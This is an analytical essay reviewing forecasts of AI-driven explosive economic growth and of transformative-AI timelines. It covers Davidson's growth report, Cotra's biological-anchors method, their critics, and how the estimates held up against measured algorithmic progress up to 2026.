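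In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek asked what would be growing. Official statistics count what humans consume or invest. Korinek imagined two trading islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The AIs' economy doubles almost every year, while the humans enjoy excellent AI services but pay more and more for energy, so their measured output rises only modestly. Korinek considered a take-off in AI alongside relative stagnation in the human economy a central scenario. Davidson came to think that an economy that includes what AIs and robots consume could plausibly sustain 30% growth for longer than the human economy could.

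Korinek also warned against projecting growth laws across structural breaks. He gave the example of the largest organisms on Earth, which stayed tiny for billions of years and then grew enormously, up to the dinosaurs. Extrapolating that trend would predict animals tall enough to touch the moon by now. Korinek thought the Industrial Revolution was such a break and that AI could be another. Davidson agreed, and revised the report to make clear that all its growth models might leave out important causes. At Korinek's suggestion, he also stated the condition in terms of accumulable inputs in general; an earlier draft had concentrated on labour and capital.

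Another reviewer thought a few decades of explosive growth were conceivable but expected consumption to reach a limit. At 30% growth a year, average income would take about 46 years to reach $4 billion, a rough guess at what Bill Gates could consume in a year. Davidson thought better technology might keep growth going for longer.

### How much could a few slow tasks hold back?

Davidson used a sandwich to explain why a century of automation has not made growth accelerate. If machines make the bread and the cheese instantly but a person still has to put the sandwich together, sandwiches get made only as fast as that person works. Jones gave the real example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine harvester. But food has become so cheap that agriculture has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of per cent, because spending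 moves to whatever remains slow and expensive to produce.

How much slow tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. If it is below 1, no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of the others. At 0.5, output is 1 ÷ (0.9/*a* + 0.1/*b*), where *a* is performance in the 90% of tasks that AI takes over (weighted by today's spending), *b* is performance in the rest, and both start at 1. If *a* grows without limit while the same workers keep doing the slow tasks, so that *b* stays at 1, output can rise at most tenfold.

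Output cannot rise more than tenfold, but reaching that limit would take almost nine years of 30% annual growth. A limit on the level of output therefore does not rule out a burst of rapid growth. Such a burst would not quite count as explosive in Davidson's detailed estimates, which required more than ten years at that rate.

Jones and Davidson disagreed about how strong the limit is. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50% if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Davidson used an elasticity of two-thirds, which he thought was standard, and got a fourfold rise. Jones's result corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. The table shows the maximum output for each elasticity and how many years of 30% growth it would take to reach it.

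| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks become free | 90% of tasks become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (implied by Jones's figure) | 1.5 times; 1.5 years | 3.8 times; 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times; 2.6 years | 10 times; 8.8 years |
| 0.67 (Davidson's figure) | 4 times; 5.3 years | 100 times; 17.6 years |

The ceilings would be higher if workers moved from the automated tasks to the slow ones. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited output from 90% of tasks, having ten times as many equally capable workers in the remaining tasks would raise the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. Davidson also pointed out that growth could keep accelerating without full automation, as long as AI took over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, for example reaching 50% of all tasks, then 80%, then 95%. If there were a fixed set of tasks that AI could never do, growth could still surge temporarily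 but could not keep accelerating.

Jones's more troubling examples are tasks that stay slow even when machines do them. More self-driving cars will not get anyone across town faster, and may add to traffic. If an AI physicist needs a larger particle collider to test its theories, it will have to wait for someone to build one. AI could design faster vehicles or find cheaper experiments, but how quickly it could do so is in dispute. By the end of their exchange, Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that the case for such growth weakens the longer it has to last.

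Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took a similar position in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), judging explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted. Their review is not fully independent, since Open Philanthropy supported it and Davidson gave feedback. The research group Epoch AI also noted in a summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, that rapid partial automation could bring a short surge despite bottlenecks. Epoch later built GATE, a model that links computing power, automation and growth. It includes a simplified version of one of Jones's concerns, the costs of adjusting to rapid investment. The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE and called it "a rich analytical framework".

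### Can growth models support such a forecast?

Some sceptics object to the method more than to any particular assumption. The figure of 0.32 for the return on research comes from an economy with human researchers, and nobody knows whether it would hold with thousands of times as much research effort. If it fell towards zero, growth would accelerate only with α above 1. Increasing returns in one firm or city may also not carry over to the whole economy, because some of that firm's or city's gains come at the expense of others. Economists who fit these models to past data still disagree about which model best explains why some countries are richer than others.

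Davidson accepted that it is reasonable to doubt all the models. But he argued that someone who doubts them should also hesitate to rule out explosive growth, because growth has risen before for reasons they claim not to understand. This argument counts against confident dismissal, but it gives little reason to prefer his 30% to, say, 5%.

Other economists' forecasts were much lower. In the survey Davidson relied on, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson noted that the survey had not mentioned AI or asked directly about extreme outcomes, though he still regarded expert opinion as the most compelling evidence for the conventional view. The economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of a growth explosion in US data. Five of his seven tests gave evidence against one,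 and the other two suggested a trend so slow that the explosion would not come until around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not in the second half of the century.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* criticises a related but stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His main targets are Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers. In one of Bostrom's models, AI becomes a thousand times more intelligent in under 18 months, whereas an economy growing at 30% a year would take 26 years to grow a thousandfold. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside economic versions of the idea, which he considers highly contentious but says "merit serious consideration". His blog does not directly address Davidson's report either.

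Part of Thorstad's argument still applies to Davidson's loop. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, a doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that large gains in hardware have brought much smaller gains in what AI can do. He thinks anyone who claims that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years needs to explain more clearly what intelligence means.

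Davidson drew on the same study of chips and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The study puts φ for computer hardware at 0.8. Hardware that doubles every two years for 43 years improves about three million times, and with φ at 0.8 this would cut research productivity about twentyfold. That is close to the fall Thorstad cites, so ideas did get harder to find. But if the number of computers is fixed and software that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many AI researchers, research effort rises in proportion to *A*, and progress accelerates whenever φ is above zero. For machine-learning software, Davidson cited an estimate of 0.85. Thorstad's evidence that φ is below 1 therefore does not refute the argument that progress would accelerate.

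In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth developed this argument for software and concluded that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns even without new chips. Davidson told the writer Pethokoukis in *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D* that in such a scenario "you don't have to do anything at all in the physical world". The simple version of the model assumes that more AI researchers mean proportionately more research. The loop is weaker if they also need computing power for experiments and its supply is fixed.

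In 2021 Jones thought machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive functions. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but his other reason for doubt was that the number of calculations a dollar could buy had risen by more than 30% a year while US productivity growth had, if anything, slowed.

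## Can computing power date the arrival of transformative AI?

Cheaper computation had not sped up the economy, but *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) assumes that this will change once a developer can afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, then projected how fast that requirement would fall and how fast the amount developers could afford would grow. The forecast was the year in which developers could first afford the required amount.

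### From biological comparisons to a date

The report measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra guessed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. She expected machines to learn less efficiently, and settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a requirement a thousand times larger.

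At the other extreme, she added up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra put most weight on artificial neural networks of roughly brain size. To estimate the computation needed to train one, she multiplied the computation behind each second of the model's thinking (10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the brain's) by the number of training examples and the length of each example, which she called the effective horizon. The horizon is roughly how long a model has to act before its performance can be judged. It is about a second for predicting the next word but might be months for learning a hard new skill. The report's median was 22 trillion examples, according to a comment on *Two-year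 update on my personal AI timelines*, the revision Cotra published in 2022. With that many examples, training takes about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP if each lasts 32 seconds and about 7 × 10³⁶ if each lasts a year. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

| Anchor | Basis | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
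| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes (750 million); examples lasting years | Below the medium horizon | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Examples lasting hours or days | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
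| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10³¹ FLOP would have cost $100 trillion. She expected the computation a dollar buys to double about every two and a half years. She also expected companies to spend much more on their largest training runs, and better algorithms to reduce the computation needed. The blogger Scott Alexander reported her results in an early review, *Biological Anchors*, as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

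Suppose that transformative AI requires ten billion times as much computation as is affordable, a gap of about 33 doublings, and that affordable computation doubles every two years. If better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, the gap closes in about 40 years. If they halve it every year, the gap closes in about 22. A requirement a thousand times larger would add 12 years in the slow case and 7 in the fast one.

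### Are brains and evolution good guides?

An estimate of the brain's computation helps only if we also know how machines compare with brains. Cotra based this comparison partly on how other human inventions compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. After Alexander published his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the reader David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander repeated the objection in *Open Thread 422* and wondered whether everyone had missed it. The objection matters because the method deducts algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, moving the starting point by five years changes the estimated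 computing requirement by a factor of 243.

The evolution anchor has a different gap, because it counts only the computation done by animals' brains and leaves out the world they lived in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that simulating such a world could take a great deal more computation, in which case 10⁴¹ is too low to be an upper limit. Cotra, however, suspected that the figure was too high. By her estimate, the whole AlphaStar training run used less computation than one second of evolution, which should have made the program about as capable as an early jellyfish. But it could play a difficult strategy game, so engineers can evidently do far better than evolution on some tasks. She kept the figure partly to allow for computation she might have missed.

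A commenter on Cotra's 2022 revision also questioned using the brain as a yardstick. Researchers had just found that language models make better use of computation if they are smaller and learn from more data. A brain would need a longer life to get more data, so it may be much larger than a machine with the same abilities would need to be. Another commenter replied that a larger network learns faster from the same data, and that general intelligence requires such fast learning.

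Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. This much more modest use may be enough for a funder who wants to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within a few decades. But the upper limit depends on the evolution anchor, the weakest part of the estimate.

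### Do the weights decide the answer?

The evolution anchor requires 10¹⁴ times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, and Cotra chose the weight for each anchor by judgement. She acknowledged that the weights depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to averaging frameworks that contradict one another. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he would in principle treat them as uncertain measurements of the same quantity and multiply their probability distributions. Suppose two equally precise bell curves are centred on 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹. Averaging them leaves two humps, while multiplying them gives a single peak at 10³⁴, a value with low probability under both curves. Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks rather than multiply them mechanically.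 He preferred a single model with two levels of training, one for the individual network and one for the researchers' search through possible designs.

Several commenters defended the averaging. They read the anchors as rival accounts of what the first transformative AI will be like, so only one can be true and multiplying them makes no sense. That reading fits the way Cotra assigned the weights, but it doesn't address Roodman's complaint that the report made little attempt to reconcile the accounts.

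The weights matter less than the range of the anchors suggests. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This is because effective computation, the amount developers can use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms, is expected to grow quickly. Alexander puts Cotra and Davidson's expected growth at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, moving all the weight from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor would shift the date by 25 years, but modest changes around the middle would shift it by only a few years.

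### Is computation what AI lacks?

In *Biological Anchors external review* (2022), Jennifer Lin questioned whether the AI designs of the time would reach general intelligence at any scale. She also doubted that evolution sets an upper limit on the computing power needed. Rerunning evolution on a computer would work only if researchers chose a set of algorithms that contained a solution and could be searched efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify one. Her review was among the winners of a contest for criticism of effective altruism.

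In the comments on *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Lin's post about the review, a reader reduced the dispute to the probability that the brain has some "special sauce" beyond the reach of current algorithms and of any feasible search for new ones. Lin put this at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while the reader considered even 5% generous. Lin agreed with this description and said that people who share her doubts may be "basically unmoved" by the rest of the calculation.

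The arithmetic supports her. Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was high enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050. Changing only the probability that no anchor is high enough, from Cotra's 10% to Lin's 50%, reduces this to about 26%. The chance by 2100 falls from almost 80% to about 44%, which puts the median date after 2100. Someone with Lin's doubts could be closer to Wallace, who gave Carlsmith's timelines premise 10%, than to Cotra.

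Yudkowsky also doubted that computation was the right thing to measure, but he thought Cotra's dates were too late. He expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report does not make. By Alexander's account, researchers had not made that kind of change in approach by 2026. The closest they came was giving models more computation to reason before they answer, a practice that began around 2024, but he did not consider this change large enough to count. Progress had mostly followed computation, as Cotra assumed. This is evidence against Lin's 50%, although it cannot show that the same designs will lead to transformative AI.

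### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050. The most important reason was that she now thought an AI would be transformative if it could automate most AI research, because this would speed up everything else. She had previously imagined one that could do almost all remote work. An AI that only did research would have less need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, which made training on short examples more plausible. She had also underestimated nearly tenfold how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting this moves the date about four years earlier in the slow case of the illustration above.

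One finding, however, implied that training a network as large as a brain would take more computing power than her report had estimated. The report had assumed that a network's need for data grows a little more slowly than its size, but later research found that it grows in proportion.

Cotra also described the social pressures on her estimate. She constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said the opposite. She admitted being less curious about their objections than she should have been. Bigger revisions would also have made her earlier judgement look worse, which gave her a reason to change her mind too slowly.

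None of her seven reasons for shorter timelines was a new estimate of how fast algorithms had been improving. One commenter asked about this, having heard that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year rather than every two and a half years.

### One bad input

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, because researchers could not work towards it as directly as towards a simple benchmark.

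The measured rate was about 200% a year, meaning that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Alexander took this figure from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 to check Davidson's later version of the model. Total effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest came from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close.

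Cotra assumed slower progress than the study had found, but this explains less than a third of the error on algorithms. Even at the study's rate, efficiency would have grown by only about 70% a year. Alexander blames the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

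Davidson's version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 using Epoch's figures. In the earlier illustration, tripling efficiency every year would close the ten-billion-fold gap in 16 years instead of 40.

The critics who examined the model's inputs have fared best. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He mainly attacked the guess that computer hardware would keep improving, which has not proved to be the problem, but he also singled out algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also called the model overconfident because it used single values for key trends. Alexander's retrospective supports this criticism, since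 the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

Forecasters who were more sceptical of rapid progress did worse on the same inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022 and later put the answers into a similar model built by Epoch, reporting the results in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The superforecasters' answers implied that algorithms would improve by 23–58% a year and spending would grow by 6–11%, which gave a median date of 2065. The experts' answers gave 2052, and Epoch's own inputs gave 2036. The measured rate of algorithmic improvement, 200% a year, is far above the superforecasters' range and inside Epoch's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tournament asked about image recognition, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls it a stretch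 to apply those answers to transformative AI.

### Too late, or unsound?

By 2026, even forecasters who expected rapid progress were revising their dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly again.

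Cotra's newer forecasts, which did not use biological anchors, were also too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February METR estimated that one model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Of the 19 test tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, the model could solve 14 at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours and gave about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by then.

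Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so the argument that 2050 was too late a date depends on newer forecasts and on the measured inputs. Crox's date of 2030 is itself a forecast. Many people in the field now expect a similar date, but they have been watching the same trends. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* contrasts AI's struggles to run a business with its soaring revenue, and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

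The method's assumption that AI would improve fairly smoothly with effective computation has held up well. The biological comparisons remain largely untested, because nobody can check how much computation a transformative AI needs until someone trains one. Alexander tries to test Cotra's horizons using METR's measurements, and suggests that AI needs a horizon of weeks to months, which would make all of Cotra's horizons wrong by at least a factor of ten. But METR measures how long a task takes a human, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples in training. A model that learns mostly from short examples may still complete long tasks, a possibility Cotra allowed for in the report.

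A forecast can also come close to today's expected dates without using a better method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. If they are right, Cotra's median will have been more than twenty years too late, even though Cotra had two decades more evidence.
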